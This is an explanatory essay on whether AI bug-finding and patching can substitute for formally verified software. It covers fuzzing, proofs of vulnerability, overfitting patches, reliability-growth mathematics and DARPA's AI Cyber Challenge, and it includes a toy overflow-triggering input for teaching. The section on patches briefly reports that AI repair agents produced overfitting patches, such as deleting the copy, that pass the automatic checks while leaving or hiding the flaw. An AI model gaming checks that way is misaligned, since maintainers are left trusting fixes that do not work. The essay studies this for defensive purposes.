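# Autonomous bug-finding and patching as an alternative to formally verified software

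## Finding, fixing and ruling out software bugs

A software bug is an error that makes a program behave in a way its developers did not intend. Most bugs are only annoying, but some are vulnerabilities, which an attacker can use to break a security property, for instance to read another user's data or run code on someone else's computer. In heuristic hardening, developers find and repair individual flaws, with no guarantee that none remain. In formal verification, they prove, with a computer checking every step, that a program meets a precise written statement of what it must do. Formal verification can exclude whole classes of flaw at once, but proofs have been so expensive to produce that few programs have them.

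AI systems have made software easier to harden by finding flaws in widely used open-source software and writing patches for some of them. From 2023 to 2025 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for cyber reasoning systems (CRSs), which find, confirm and patch vulnerabilities without human help. It is easiest to see what a CRS does, and what a proof would add, with a program short enough to read in full.

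### A length field without a check

Suppose a program opens files with a very simple layout. The first byte gives the length of a name, at most 16 characters, and the name itself follows. This C function reads it:

```c
void read_name(const uint8_t *file, size_t size) {
    char name[16];
    if (size == 0) return;
    size_t len = file[0];
    memcpy(name, file + 1, len);
    show(name, len);
}
```

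Here `file` is the file's content in memory and `size` is its actual length in bytes. `memcpy` copies `len` bytes into `name`, and `show` displays them. A file with the byte 5 followed by "Alice" works as intended. But a byte can hold any value up to 255, and whoever makes the file chooses it. If the first byte is 40 and forty letters follow, the function writes 40 bytes into a 16-byte space, and the last 24 overwrite whatever lies next to `name`. C does not check for this. The neighbouring memory often holds the address where the program continues after the function ends, so an attacker who chooses the bytes carefully may be able to redirect the program to their own instructions.

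The missing check can also expose other data in memory. If a file contains only two bytes, the value 10 and a single letter, the program still copies ten bytes into `name`. They fit, but only one comes from the file. The other nine come from the memory after it, and `show` displays them, which could reveal part of a password.

### How a fuzzer and a language model find it

Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs to provoke crashes. LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a fuzzer from the open-source project behind the Clang compiler, is a typical tool. It needs a fuzzing harness, a small program that feeds the fuzzer's inputs to the code under test. For this example the harness is almost nothing:

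```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    read_name(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer starts from sample files and changes them at random. The compiler adds counters to the program that record which parts of the code each input reaches. The fuzzer keeps any input that reaches a new part and varies it further. Because `read_name` has so little code to reach, the fuzzer will soon turn the Alice file into the forty-letter file by inserting letters and increasing the first byte.

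The program may well show no sign of the error then, because it can overwrite its own memory and carry on. Developers therefore combine the fuzzer with a sanitizer, instrumentation that makes a hidden error stop the program visibly. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* detects reads and writes outside the bounds of a piece of memory, and uses of memory the program has already released. Such an error can be as small as the one in Microsoft's *error heap buffer overflow*, where a program copies ten bytes into a space of nine. On the forty-letter file, the sanitizer stops the program at the copy and prints the kind of access and the line of code, and the fuzzer saves the file to disk. The instrumented program typically runs at half speed, and LLVM advises against shipping it to users, so sanitizers are used to find flaws in testing rather than to protect users after release.

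A language model can look for bugs without a crash to start from. It can read the function, trace `file[0]` into `len` and `len` into `memcpy`, and notice that the function never checks `len` in between. The suspected bug may not be real, because another part of the program could already have checked the length. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the AI Cyber Challenge, describes the usual procedure, in which the system collects candidate bugs, often with the help of tools that analyse code without running it, discards the unlikely ones and then tries to build an input that triggers each of the rest. Here, the Python expression `bytes([40]) + b"A" * 40` would produce such an input.

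That input, like the file the fuzzer saved, is a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that demonstrably triggers a flaw. Despite the name, a PoV is a test case, not a mathematical proof. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) describes it as narrower than the original suspicion, because it covers one path and one input, but also stronger, because anyone can run it before and after a repair. The paper also insists on a third outcome besides "reproduced" and "blocked". If the program fails to build or the test times out, the result is inconclusive, and a system that overlooks this can mistake a broken test for a successful repair.

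Fuzzers and language models miss different flaws, though some escape both. PNG image files carry checksums, and a random change almost always makes them invalid, so the program rejects the file before the fuzzer can reach deeper code. LLVM's remedy is a special build with the checksum turned off; a model that knows the format can write a script that computes the right value. However, a model can accept a check that only looks sound. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, an essay on combining language models with fuzzers, describes a case in Little CMS, a colour-management library. A function compares the colour model of the incoming pixels with the one the library expects, and matching models normally have the same number of channels. But one wildcard value skips the comparison, so a crafted file can declare 13 channels. Much later, in another source file, a loop then runs 13 times over memory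 meant for a four-byte pixel. Someone reading the check on its own would accept it. A fuzzer is also unlikely to find the flaw, because the mismatch doesn't register as progress in its coverage counts. Most finalists in the AI Cyber Challenge used both methods, and Zhang and colleagues found that even a model's failed attempts at a PoV were useful as starting inputs for fuzzers.

### Good and bad patches

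A repair to `read_name` belongs just before the copy. Here is a natural one:

```c
if (len > sizeof name) return;
```

Since `sizeof name` is 16, the function now rejects the forty-letter file and still displays Alice. Kim, Min and colleagues (2026), in *PatchIsland*, list the three checks that automatic repair systems usually apply: the patched program compiles, the PoV no longer works, and the program's own tests still pass. A patch that passes every automatic check is a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct. This one is plausible, and the two-byte file still leaks nine bytes of memory. The complete repair compares the length with both limits:

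```c
if (len > sizeof name || len > size - 1) return;
```

A plausible patch that passes the available tests but leaves the defect in place or breaks other behaviour is called an overfitting patch. Some are much cruder than the sixteen-byte check, such as deleting the copy or returning at the top of the function. These patches also stop the attack, and they pass when a project has few functional tests. Kim and colleagues saw repair agents produce them. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that a plausible patch can also introduce new vulnerabilities.

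*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes repairing the broken rule at its source from guarding the spot where the program crashed. Replaying the PoV and the tests cannot distinguish the two. Both repairs to `read_name` give identical results on the forty-letter file and the Alice file, and only someone who asks what `len` is supposed to mean will think to try the two-byte file.

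*ComPass* (2026), a paper on assessing patches automatically, counts a plausible patch as correct if it is equivalent to the developer's intended fix, and as overfitting otherwise. This standard is convenient for research, but developers' own fixes can overfit too. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe an example in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive entry named `../escape.txt` could end up outside the directory meant to receive it. In 2016 the maintainers added a check that the entry's full path begins with the directory's path. They had understood the weakness and put the check in the right place, but it only compared characters, so when the directory was `/tmp/x/target`, a file in `/tmp/x/target_EVIL` passed. The maintainers fixed this more than nine years later by comparing against the directory's path plus its separator.

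### Why tests cannot show absence

If a fuzzer ran for a month after the complete repair without a crash, that would show only that the inputs it tried did no visible harm. Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *On the reliability of programs* that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs but never to show their ...". His example was a machine that multiplied pairs of 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ such pairs, and at 2¹⁴ multiplications a second it would take about 30,000 years to try each once. Testing `read_name` exhaustively would take far longer, because there are 2²⁰⁴⁸ different files of 256 bytes.

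The rule has an exception, which the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* explains: if a function has finitely many possible inputs, one can sometimes test them all. `read_name` is closer to this case than the large number of possible inputs suggests, because whether the copy stays within bounds depends only on the first byte and the size of the file, not on the letters. For files of 1 to 256 bytes, there are 65,536 combinations, which a computer can test almost instantly. But the claim that the letters make no difference comes from reading the code, not from testing it. That claim is already a small piece of proof, and Dijkstra himself concluded that programmers have to use a program's internal structure to justify trust in it.

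### The same code in a memory-safe language

A memory-safe language is one whose rules exclude most memory errors. Rust and Java are examples. In Rust the function looks much the same:

```rust
fn read_name(file: &[u8]) {
    let mut name = [0u8; 16];
    if file.is_empty() { return; }
    let len = file[0] as usize;
    name[..len].copy_from_slice(&file[1..1 + len]);
    show(&name[..len]);
}
```

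The programmer has forgotten the check here too, but in Rust a reference to a stretch of memory includes its length, and the program checks every range against that length before using it. With either the forty-letter file or the two-byte file, the program stops with an error message, without overwriting memory or leaking data. An attacker can still make the program stop, which matters if it is a server, and the checks don't prevent mistakes in its logic, such as showing the name to the wrong user. Rust also lets programmers switch off some of the rules in blocks marked `unsafe`. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an introductory essay, researchers have formally verified that Rust's rules guarantee memory safety, but nobody has verified the compiler that enforces them.

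### What a proof states and assumes

A formal proof begins with a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do. One possible specification for `read_name` has three requirements, which apply to every file. The function must touch no memory outside `file` and `name`. If the file is not empty and its first byte is at most 16 and at most `size − 1`, the function must show exactly that many of the bytes after it. Otherwise, the function must show nothing.

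A verification tool turns the memory part into conditions that must hold whenever the program reaches the copy:

len ≤ 16 and len ≤ size − 1

In the original function, nothing implies either condition, so the proof fails. With the sixteen-byte check, only the left-hand condition follows, so the proof fails again, even if nobody has thought of the two-byte file. With the complete repair, both conditions follow, because the program reaches the copy only when both comparisons are false. This argument covers all possible files without running the program on any of them. A proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step obeys the rules of logic, then confirms it.

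The best-known large-scale proof is for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, says the proof shows that the C code can do only what the specification allows. The seL4 project points out that this rules out buffer overflows like the one in `read_name` without further work.

Such a theorem depends on the trusted computing base (TCB), the parts that a proof assumes to be correct. *seL4's What the Proofs Assume* lists these parts for the microkernel, including about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, about 1,200 lines of code that start the system, the hardware, and devices that write to memory directly. The proof also depends on the logic being consistent and the checker having checked the proof correctly, though seL4's developers think problems are much more likely in the hardware and low-level code.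 The TCB once included the compiler, but on some processors an automatic tool now verifies the compiler's output, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted there.

The specification is a different kind of weak point, because a proof covers only what the specification contains. If the specification of `read_name` covered only memory use, a function that returned immediately and never showed a name would satisfy it. The specification can also be wrong. If the designers of the file format meant the first byte to count itself as well, and the specification misses this, the function will show one byte too many every time and can still be proved to meet the specification. Trustworthy Systems acknowledges that users may expect things of the seL4 kernel that the proved properties do not capture. For example, the proof that seL4 keeps data secret does not cover what an attacker might learn by timing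 it.

An assertion, a condition written into the code that the program tests as it runs, is a middle ground between a patch and a proof. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a tool called CODE-AUGUR that uses assertions to find bugs. When a language model judges some code to be safe, the tool makes it write the assumptions behind that judgement as assertions, which a fuzzer then tries to violate. In the satellite-navigation program GPSD, one assertion required that the number of visible satellites not exceed the size of an array. The maintainers had responded to an overflow by limiting a single loop, but the assertion exposed roughly ten other places that still copied unchecked numbers into the same variable. An assertion is therefore a partial specification, although the program checks it only on the inputs it receives.

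Where the old code is too tangled to verify, developers can replace it with a verified rewrite, a new implementation with a proof that it meets its specification. Existing software may not work with the replacement, however. For example, miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that encrypts web traffic, has a different interface from the popular OpenSSL library, so applications would need rewriting to adopt it.

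### From report to installed fix

A correct patch protects a machine only once it is installed there. Someone who finds the flaw in `read_name` would normally report it privately to the maintainers, preferably with the PoV, and often with a date after which the finder will publish it. The maintainers then triage the report by reproducing the failure, checking whether an attacker could supply such a file, judging how serious the flaw is and looking for duplicates. Fuzzers produce many duplicates, since one missing check causes crashes on the forty-letter file and thousands of similar files. Kim and colleagues describe triage and patch writing as still largely manual, and a growing bottleneck.

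Next someone writes the patch, and the maintainers review it and release a new version. An advisory lists the affected versions, usually under a number from CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Makers of other products that contain the library then have to adopt the new version and release their own updates. Finally, users install the updates or receive them automatically. Attackers can learn from a published patch where the flaw was and exploit it on any machine that hasn't been updated.

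A flaw is a zero-day until a fix exists, whether or not the software's maintainers know about it. An attacker may have found it long ago and kept it secret. The chance that a defender will find the same flaw depends on the rediscovery rate, also called the collision rate, which is the share of vulnerabilities known to one party that another finds independently within a given time. If the rate is high, inexpensive searches let defenders find and fix many of the flaws attackers already hold, but if it is low, defenders can fix a great many flaws and still leave most of the attackers' flaws in place.

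### Replacement, postponement or neither

Finding and fixing bugs cheaply could replace proofs for most purposes if the remaining flaws became so rare, or so hard to find, that attackers gave up on them. It might instead only postpone the need for proofs, by keeping the danger tolerable until they become affordable for ordinary software. It may also do neither, if new code brings in flaws as fast as the old ones disappear, if patches stop little beyond the attack used to demonstrate the bug, or if fixes pile up between the private report and the installed update. The outcome depends first on whether the number of bugs left in a program falls at all as people keep removing them.

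## Models of whether repeated bug-fixing makes software safe

A correct fix leaves a program with one fewer bug, but an attacker needs only one of those that remain. The program's safety depends more on how long it takes to find the next bug than on how many are left. People who agree that AI has made searching for bugs much cheaper disagree about how that time will change. Fairly simple mathematics, most of it older than language models, shows what each position has to assume.

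### Mozilla, Schneier and Galois

*The zero-days are numbered*, an April 2026 blog post by Firefox's maker, Mozilla, gives the most hopeful view. Mozilla argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will soon be able to find them all. Attackers used to have an advantage because automatic tools missed some bugs that a skilled person could find. They could spend months of expert work on a single flaw, which defenders could not do across a whole browser. Mozilla tried an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview and found no kind of bug that people could discover and the model could not. It also had not seen any bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, and it expects this to remain true because its programmers build Firefox in modules that people can understand.

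A finite number of bugs can still be too many to find and fix, though, and the bugs found so far provide little evidence about those that neither people nor the model can find yet. Mozilla's argument also holds only if developers remove bugs faster than they add them. The company itself sees a danger that code written with AI may outgrow human comprehension, and that its bugs may then become harder to find at least as fast as the tools improve.

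Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, agreed with Mozilla in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), provided defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly. Three weeks earlier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, he had argued that a patch permanently stops attackers from using a flaw and that defenders can share the cost of searching. But he is less confident that AI will patch flaws as easily as it finds them, because patching takes more testing and a better understanding of the whole system. Much of the software in devices such as cars and security cameras also has no team to update it. Schneier's argument assumes that a patch removes the whole flaw, which the sixteen-byte check in `read_name` did not do. It also assumes a high rediscovery rate, so that defenders mostly fix bugs that attackers would otherwise have used.

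In *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois, which sells formal verification, drew the opposite conclusion from Mozilla's work. It argues that defenders have to find every exploitable bug because attackers need only one, and that AI is giving far more people the means to attack. Galois therefore wants AI to write proofs for critical components, such as memory isolation and access control, so that whole classes of flaw never reach users. This argument holds only if defenders miss enough bugs that an attacker can find one at a reasonable cost. It also applies to partly verified software, where one bug in the unproved part may be enough for an attacker.

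### How the time to the next find grows

Reliability engineers studied a similar problem in the 1990s, asking how quickly failures become rarer if developers fix each bug as it appears. *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) derives a limit on the failure rate that depends only on the number of bugs and the hours of use. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) reaches a closely related result by analogy with thermodynamics, and *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (Anderson, 2002) applies it to attackers and defenders.

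Suppose a searcher finds a certain bug at an average rate *r*. For a bug that takes 1,000 hours to find on average, *r* is 0.001 per hour. If the chance is the same in every hour, the probability that the bug is still there after *t* hours is

e^(−rt)

The bug can add to later discoveries only if it has survived, so its expected contribution to the later discovery rate is

r · e^(−rt)

This is small for easy bugs, which have almost certainly gone, and also for very hard ones, which are still there but which hardly anyone will find. To locate the maximum, one differentiates with respect to *r*, which gives (1 − rt) · e^(−rt). This is zero when r = 1/t, and the contribution is then 1/(et), where e is about 2.718. No bug can contribute more than that, whatever its difficulty, so for *N* bugs

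later discovery rate ≤ N/(et)

With 1,000 bugs and 10,000 hours of searching, the limit is about 0.037 finds an hour, or one every 27 hours. Ten times as much searching lowers the limit to one every 272 hours. To guarantee no more than one find per year of continuous searching, the defender would need to search for about 3.2 million hours.

A program reaches this worst-case limit only if all its bugs are equally hard to find and the search has lasted exactly as long as it takes, on average, to find a given bug. The table shows how much the difficulty matters after 10,000 hours of searching, for a program that starts with 1,000 equally hard bugs.

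| Average time to find each bug | Bugs left | Average time to the next find |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | almost certainly none | 22,000 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 368 | 27 hours |
| 100,000 hours | 905 | 110 hours |
| 1,000,000 hours | 990 | 1,010 hours |

The program with 990 bugs left is much safer than the one with 368, so the number of remaining bugs is a poor measure of danger.

Real programs contain a mixture of easy and hard bugs. If 1,000 bugs are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude of difficulty, so that each tenfold step contains 200 of them, Bishop and Bloomfield's formula gives about one find every 115 hours instead of 27. They expect their limit to be too pessimistic by less than a factor of ten for most realistic systems. Brady and colleagues argued that in a large program the discovery rate falls in proportion to 1/t over a wide range, with a constant smaller than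 *N*. This requires a wide spread of difficulties, so it cannot hold for every set of bugs, as the first row of the table shows. They pointed to records of commercial software that showed roughly this spread among the rarer bugs.

Bishop and Bloomfield assume that developers fix a bug the first time it appears, that a fix leaves the other bugs as they were, and that people go on using the program in the same way. If a bug has to cause several failures before developers fix it, the limit is multiplied by that number. According to Anderson, IBM used to fix bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time customers reported them. In the example, waiting for eight reports would change the worst case from one find every 27 hours to one every three and a half. Bishop and Bloomfield also checked the limit against an experiment with three programs that contained 31 known faults in total, and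 most of the times between failures were longer than the predicted minimum. This supports the mathematics, but the result may not hold for attacks, because the experiment used random inputs and attackers choose theirs.

### When both sides search faster

Now suppose that a new AI model makes every bug *s* times easier to find, for attackers and defenders alike. Each bug's contribution becomes

s · r · e^(−srt)

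Its maximum is now at r = 1/(st) and is again 1/(et), so the speed-up cancels out. A model that works a hundred times faster lets defenders remove bugs that are much harder to find in their 10,000 hours, but attackers also search for the remaining bugs a hundred times faster, so in the worst case they still find one every 27 hours. The same happens if searching becomes cheaper rather than faster and both sides buy more of it. Anderson stated the result for openness, where publishing a program's source code makes its bugs easier to find but in the long run helps attack and defence equally.

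A tenfold speed-up for both sides leaves the worst case unchanged, but it can make a particular program safer or more dangerous. In the table, it moves a program up by one row. If the program's bugs used to take 10,000 hours each to find, the time to the next find rises from 27 hours to 22,000, and Mozilla is right. If they used to take 100,000 hours each, it falls from 110 hours to 27, and the program becomes more dangerous. If the bugs are evenly spread in difficulty, nothing changes until the search reaches the hardest ones. Mozilla's optimism therefore depends on the best models being able to reach Firefox's hardest bugs now or soon.

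### What gives one side an advantage

The cancellation requires both sides to speed up by the same factor. If attackers become *a* times faster and defenders *d* times faster, the limit becomes

(a/d) · N/(et)

By using a hundredfold speed-up before anyone else has it, a defender could limit attackers to finding one bug every 2,700 hours in the example's worst case. If only attackers had the speed-up, they might find a bug every 16 minutes. Mozilla had the defender's lead when it tried Mythos Preview early. Such a lead is temporary, but the bugs the defender removes in the meantime stay removed. In a later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* (2005), Anderson stresses that his result holds only in equilibrium and that delays of this kind may dominate in practice. At the time, most attacks over networks used flaws that already had a patch.

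Defenders also have an advantage if only they have the source code. Anderson quotes an estimate that bugs in mature systems are three to five times harder to find without it. At a factor of four, the 27 hours become 109. Defenders of open-source software don't have this advantage, and Schneier expects that AI models will soon be good enough to find flaws in commercial products from the shipped program alone.

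New code helps attackers because defenders have had less time to search it. Suppose defenders have searched a program with 1,000 bugs for 10,000 hours, and a release then adds 50 more. After 100 hours of searching the new code, its bugs turn up at a rate of at most 50/(e × 100) per hour, or about one every five and a half hours. That limit is five times the limit for the old bugs. Anderson describes a rough equilibrium in which each round of new code cancels the gain from fixing bugs since the last round. In that equilibrium, software that grows faster is permanently less dependable.

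Finally, the defender's methods may be unable to find a bug at all. If a fuzzing harness never calls a function, the rate *r* for the bugs in it is zero, and they will survive any amount of fuzzing. An attacker who looks there may find them in an afternoon. Brady and colleagues noticed something similar in ordinary testing. When a team that now finds very little hands the program to another tester, the new tester quickly finds important bugs. Bugs can also fall outside the scope of an audit. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap*, an essay by a firm that audits cryptographic code, describes the first two known exploits against live zero-knowledge circuits, a kind of cryptographic program that checks a claim without seeing the secret data behind it. In both cases the developers had not completed a setup step correctly. A simple prompt to a language model detects the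 mistake at once, but audits usually don't cover that step. The firm's own AI tools also missed bugs that the firm found later, and running a tool for longer won't help if it reliably misses something.

### The cost of finding the rest

If the discovery rate falls as 1/t, the total number of bugs found grows only with the logarithm of the search time, which makes it hard to find every bug. In the example with 200 bugs for each tenfold step in difficulty, searching from 1,000 to 10,000 hours finds about 200 bugs, and the next 200 take until 100,000 hours.

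Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, saw this pattern in practice when they ran two widely used fuzzers on almost three hundred open-source programs, for more than four years of processor time in total. They found that a fuzzer with twice the machines finds the same bugs in half the time, but that each additional vulnerability takes exponentially more time. They compare this to collecting baseball cards, where each new card takes longer to get because most packets contain cards the collector already has.

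The sound part of Galois's argument is that an attacker may need only one bug, provided it is serious enough to exploit. An attacker who comes later also faces the steep part of the curve, but the effort grows exponentially only for someone trying to find all the bugs. In the example, finding the next bug after 10,000 hours still takes only about 115 hours.

The experiments tested only fuzzers. A language model may find in minutes a bug that a fuzzer would take centuries to hit, so switching to one starts a new curve, with bugs ranked differently by difficulty. Experiments with language models are needed to show whether that curve flattens in the same way.

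### Sparse or dense vulnerabilities

If vulnerabilities are sparse, each fix removes a noticeable share of what attackers could find, but if they are dense, it removes almost none of it. Schneier's list of unknowns about AI and security includes how plentiful vulnerabilities are.

In Anderson's extreme example of the dense case, a system has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average, so an attacker will find one after about 1,000 hours. A defender who searches for a million hours will find and fix about 1,000 bugs, and the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is one in a thousand. If the system had only 2,000 such bugs and the defender fixed 1,000, the chance would be one in two.

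In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), security engineer Eric Rescorla examined how often people found vulnerabilities in programs as the programs aged, and could not rule out that the rate stayed constant for long periods. A bug that a well-meaning researcher finds and keeps secret does no harm unless attackers find it too. Disclosing it leads to a patch but also exposes machines that haven't installed the patch. If a program has so many bugs that fixing one makes updated machines hardly any safer, the harm to unpatched machines may outweigh the benefit.

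The constant rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because *t* in the models measures searching effort, while Rescorla's data run by calendar time. If more people look for bugs every year, they can find the same number annually even as fewer remain. Anderson thought the data fitted the very slow improvement in his own model about as well as they fitted a constant rate.

Critics concentrated on the chance that attackers would find the same bug. In a reply on the Bugtraq mailing list, Cramer (2004) objected to Rescorla's estimate that this chance was close to zero for most bugs. The estimate rested on the very large number of bugs in software, most of which may not be vulnerabilities. A programmer on another list wrote that, in his experience, the bugs different people found were strongly correlated. Rescorla answered that independent rediscovery was an open question that needed more study.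 AI may well change how often it happens. If attackers and defenders run similar models on the same code, they will probably find more of the same bugs than two people with different habits would, which makes fixing bugs more worthwhile. The overlap will be smaller if attackers use a better model or give it instructions that no defender thought of.

### What a proof changes

In these models, searching lowers the chance that a bug has survived, whereas a valid proof sets the discovery rate to zero for every bug in the class it covers. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 bugs in the first example are memory errors, and a proof excludes them all. The other 300 can still lead to one find every 91 hours in the worst case, compared with every 27 hours without the proof. That makes little difference to an attacker who can use another kind of bug, but no later improvement in attackers' tools will uncover any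 of the 700 memory errors.

A proof that covers everything an attacker could exploit in a small component gives a different benefit. *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* extends Bishop and Bloomfield's theory to programs that probably contain no defects. If there is a 99 percent chance that a program has none, there is at least a 99 percent chance that it will never fail because of one, however long it runs. Testing alone cannot give this assurance for a program that probably still has bugs, because the guarantee from testing grows only in proportion to the time spent on it.

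The remaining one percent must include mistakes in the proof's assumptions and specification. For example, zkSecurity mentions that the mathematical model may leave out a value the attacker controls, or that developers may connect the verified part incorrectly to the rest of the program. Searching for bugs can help with such mistakes. A reader commenting on LWN's *Firefox* (2026), a short news item on Mozilla's post, said that language models are good at finding code that no sensible person would have intended, even when it meets its specification.

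### Observations that would tell the models apart

Finding many bugs in one scan is consistent with all of these models, so the second and third scans of the same code are more informative. The next table compares three imaginary programs that a defender scans repeatedly with the same tool, for 10,000 hours each time, fixing every bug it finds.

| Bugs in the program at the start | Finds in scans 1 to 4 | Time to the next find after 4 scans | After 40 scans |
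|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, each taking 10,000 hours on average | 632, 233, 86, 31 | 550 hours | practically never |
| 1,000, spread evenly from 10 hours to a million | 649, 59, 34, 24 | 480 hours | 6,900 hours |
| 1 million, each taking a billion hours | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 hours | 1,000 hours |

Mozilla hopes for the first row, where yields soon fall to nothing. In the second, yields fall steeply at first but then level off, and safety grows only in proportion to the defender's effort. In the third, repeated scanning achieves nothing. The first two programs look almost the same after one scan, and it takes several more scans with the same tool to see which will run out of bugs. Firefox's fixes rose from 22 after scans with an earlier Claude model to 271 with Mythos Preview, but because the model changed, this increase is no evidence about how many bugs remain. Falling yields can also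 mislead if the tool has only run out of bugs in the part of the code it can reach.

The overlap between two independent searches gives a separate estimate of how many bugs can be found. If two teams search the same version and each finds 100 bugs, 50 of them the same, this suggests that each found about half of roughly 200 findable bugs. If they share only one, the estimate is 10,000. The estimate is too low when both teams find the easy bugs first, and more so if they use the same AI model. High overlap between defenders is therefore weaker evidence that few bugs remain than high overlap between defenders and real attackers, which is harder to measure because attackers don't publish the bugs they find.

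In any program still under development, the rate at which searchers find bugs depends in the long run on how many bugs developers add. If developers add 20 findable bugs a month, searchers will eventually find about 20 a month, however good their tools are. Better tools only shorten the time each bug exists. To separate new bugs from old ones, researchers have to trace each bug to the change that introduced it. If developers add few bugs, and searchers find fewer over time and often find the same ones, that would support Mozilla's view. Evidence that searchers keep finding bugs in old code at a steady rate, with little overlap between them, would support Galois's claim that patching cannot catch up. All these estimates are harder to judge because researchers seldom know how many bugs a program had at the start unless they inserted the bugs themselves.

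## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge as a controlled test

For the 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real open-source programs, and seven cyber reasoning systems (CRSs) searched the programs for about 143 hours. Because the organisers knew how many flaws they had planted, they could measure what share the systems missed.

### Rules and scoring

According to Zhang and colleagues' review of the competition, the organisers used 24 repositories, 14 in C and 10 in Java. The smallest, libexif, has 16,000 lines of code, and the largest, the network analyser Wireshark, has 4.9 million. The flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java, included memory corruption, path traversal (the weakness in plexus-utils) and command injection. The organisers based most of them on old, published flaws but wrote them by hand so that a language model could not recall the answers from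 its training data.

Of the 48 scored challenges, 16 were full scans, in which a flaw could be anywhere in the code, and 32 were delta scans, in which the systems had to find flaws that a recent change had introduced. Each system received the source code, the tools for building and fuzzing it and, in delta scans, the change itself (lkmidas, 2025, *20250808 aixcc recap*). The changes with planted flaws were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, so the search in those challenges was fairly narrow. Every scored challenge came with at least one fuzzing harness from OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects.

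*ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han et al., 2025), the winning team's technical report, describes the working conditions. A cyber reasoning system had six hours for a delta scan and twelve for a full scan, and had to handle up to eight challenges at once. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Apart from these services, the systems could use the internet only to fetch what they needed to build the programs.

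A PoV earned up to two points and a patch up to six. Submissions at the last minute earned half the points. The organisers also sent alerts from static-analysis tools, some of them false, and a CRS could earn up to one point for judging an alert correctly. It could also bundle the PoV, patch and alert for the same flaw. A correct bundle earned up to seven points, and a wrong one could lose as many because it would mislead a developer.

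The organisers multiplied the points for each challenge by an accuracy factor,

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where *r* is the share of correct submissions. A system that was right nine times out of ten lost practically nothing, and one that was right half the time lost 6 percent. This is lenient. A maintainer who had to reject every second patch would probably stop reading them.

The test of the patches was stricter. Judges ran each patch against the PoVs of all seven teams and then reviewed it by hand. If a CRS had repaired `read_name` with the sixteen-byte check, the patch would have stopped the CRS's own forty-letter file, but it would have failed if another team had submitted the two-byte file.

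### How Atlantis works

The winner, Team Atlanta, came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH. When a challenge arrives, their system, Atlantis, starts a manager on a separate group of machines. The manager builds several versions of the target program, including one that records which code an input reaches, and locates the harnesses. It then calculates how much of the remaining budget the challenge may use.

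Next, the manager starts two bug-finding systems. Atlantis-Multilang works on every challenge, and either Atlantis-C or Atlantis-Java joins it:

- Atlantis-C runs several fuzzers side by side, because each copes well with different programs, and passes useful inputs from one to another. Language models supply some of the starting inputs.
- Atlantis-Java first looks for sensitive functions, such as one that sends a command to a database, and steers its fuzzer towards them.
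- Atlantis-Multilang relies most on language models. They infer the input format from the harness, look for suspicious code and write inputs meant to trigger it.

When an input causes a crash, the manager replays it in a copy of the organisers' environment. In a delta scan, the manager also confirms that the old version does not crash. It then compares the stack trace, the list of functions that were active at the crash, with those of earlier crashes. If the crash looks new, it submits the input as a PoV and requests a patch.

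Atlantis has eight patching agents, six built by Team Atlanta and two that anyone can download. Each agent searches the code for the cause of the bug, writes a patch and applies the usual three checks for plausibility. If the patch fails a check, the agent uses the result in its next attempt. Atlantis accepts the first patch that passes all three, then bundles it with the proof of vulnerability (PoV) and any matching alert. The rules allowed patches without a PoV, but Team Atlanta chose not to submit any.

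The team's incomplete logs from the final show 1,003 candidate PoVs, 118 of which passed the organisers' automatic check. After removing duplicates, the judges credited Atlantis with 43. Atlantis also submitted 37 patches that counted, 31 of which were correct.

### Buttercup and RoboDuck

According to *AIxCC finals* (2025), a preview of the results by Trail of Bits, the security firm that came second, the finalists differed mainly on whether AI should replace or supplement conventional tools and on how readily a system should submit uncertain work. The firm's own system, Buttercup, and Theori's RoboDuck, which came third, took nearly opposite approaches.

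Buttercup follows a fixed sequence of steps and uses a language model only where conventional tools fall short. The models write inputs for ordinary fuzzers, and Buttercup has no separate stage for listing suspicious code. Four agents share the patching: one finds the cause, another chooses a strategy, the third writes the change, and the last examines failed attempts and gives advice. Trail of Bits avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it believed cheaper ones would be good enough if each task was small and clear. According to Trail of Bits (2025), Buttercup found 28 flaws and patched 19.

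RoboDuck gives its models much more freedom. It starts with a list of suspected bugs from language models and from Infer, a static analyser. A model then judges each suspected bug, and RoboDuck uses the probability that the model assigns to its answer as a measure of confidence. One agent tries to write an input that reaches the suspect code, and another tries to turn that input into a PoV. If there is still no PoV after 45 minutes, RoboDuck may submit a patch anyway, depending on the results of its earlier patches.

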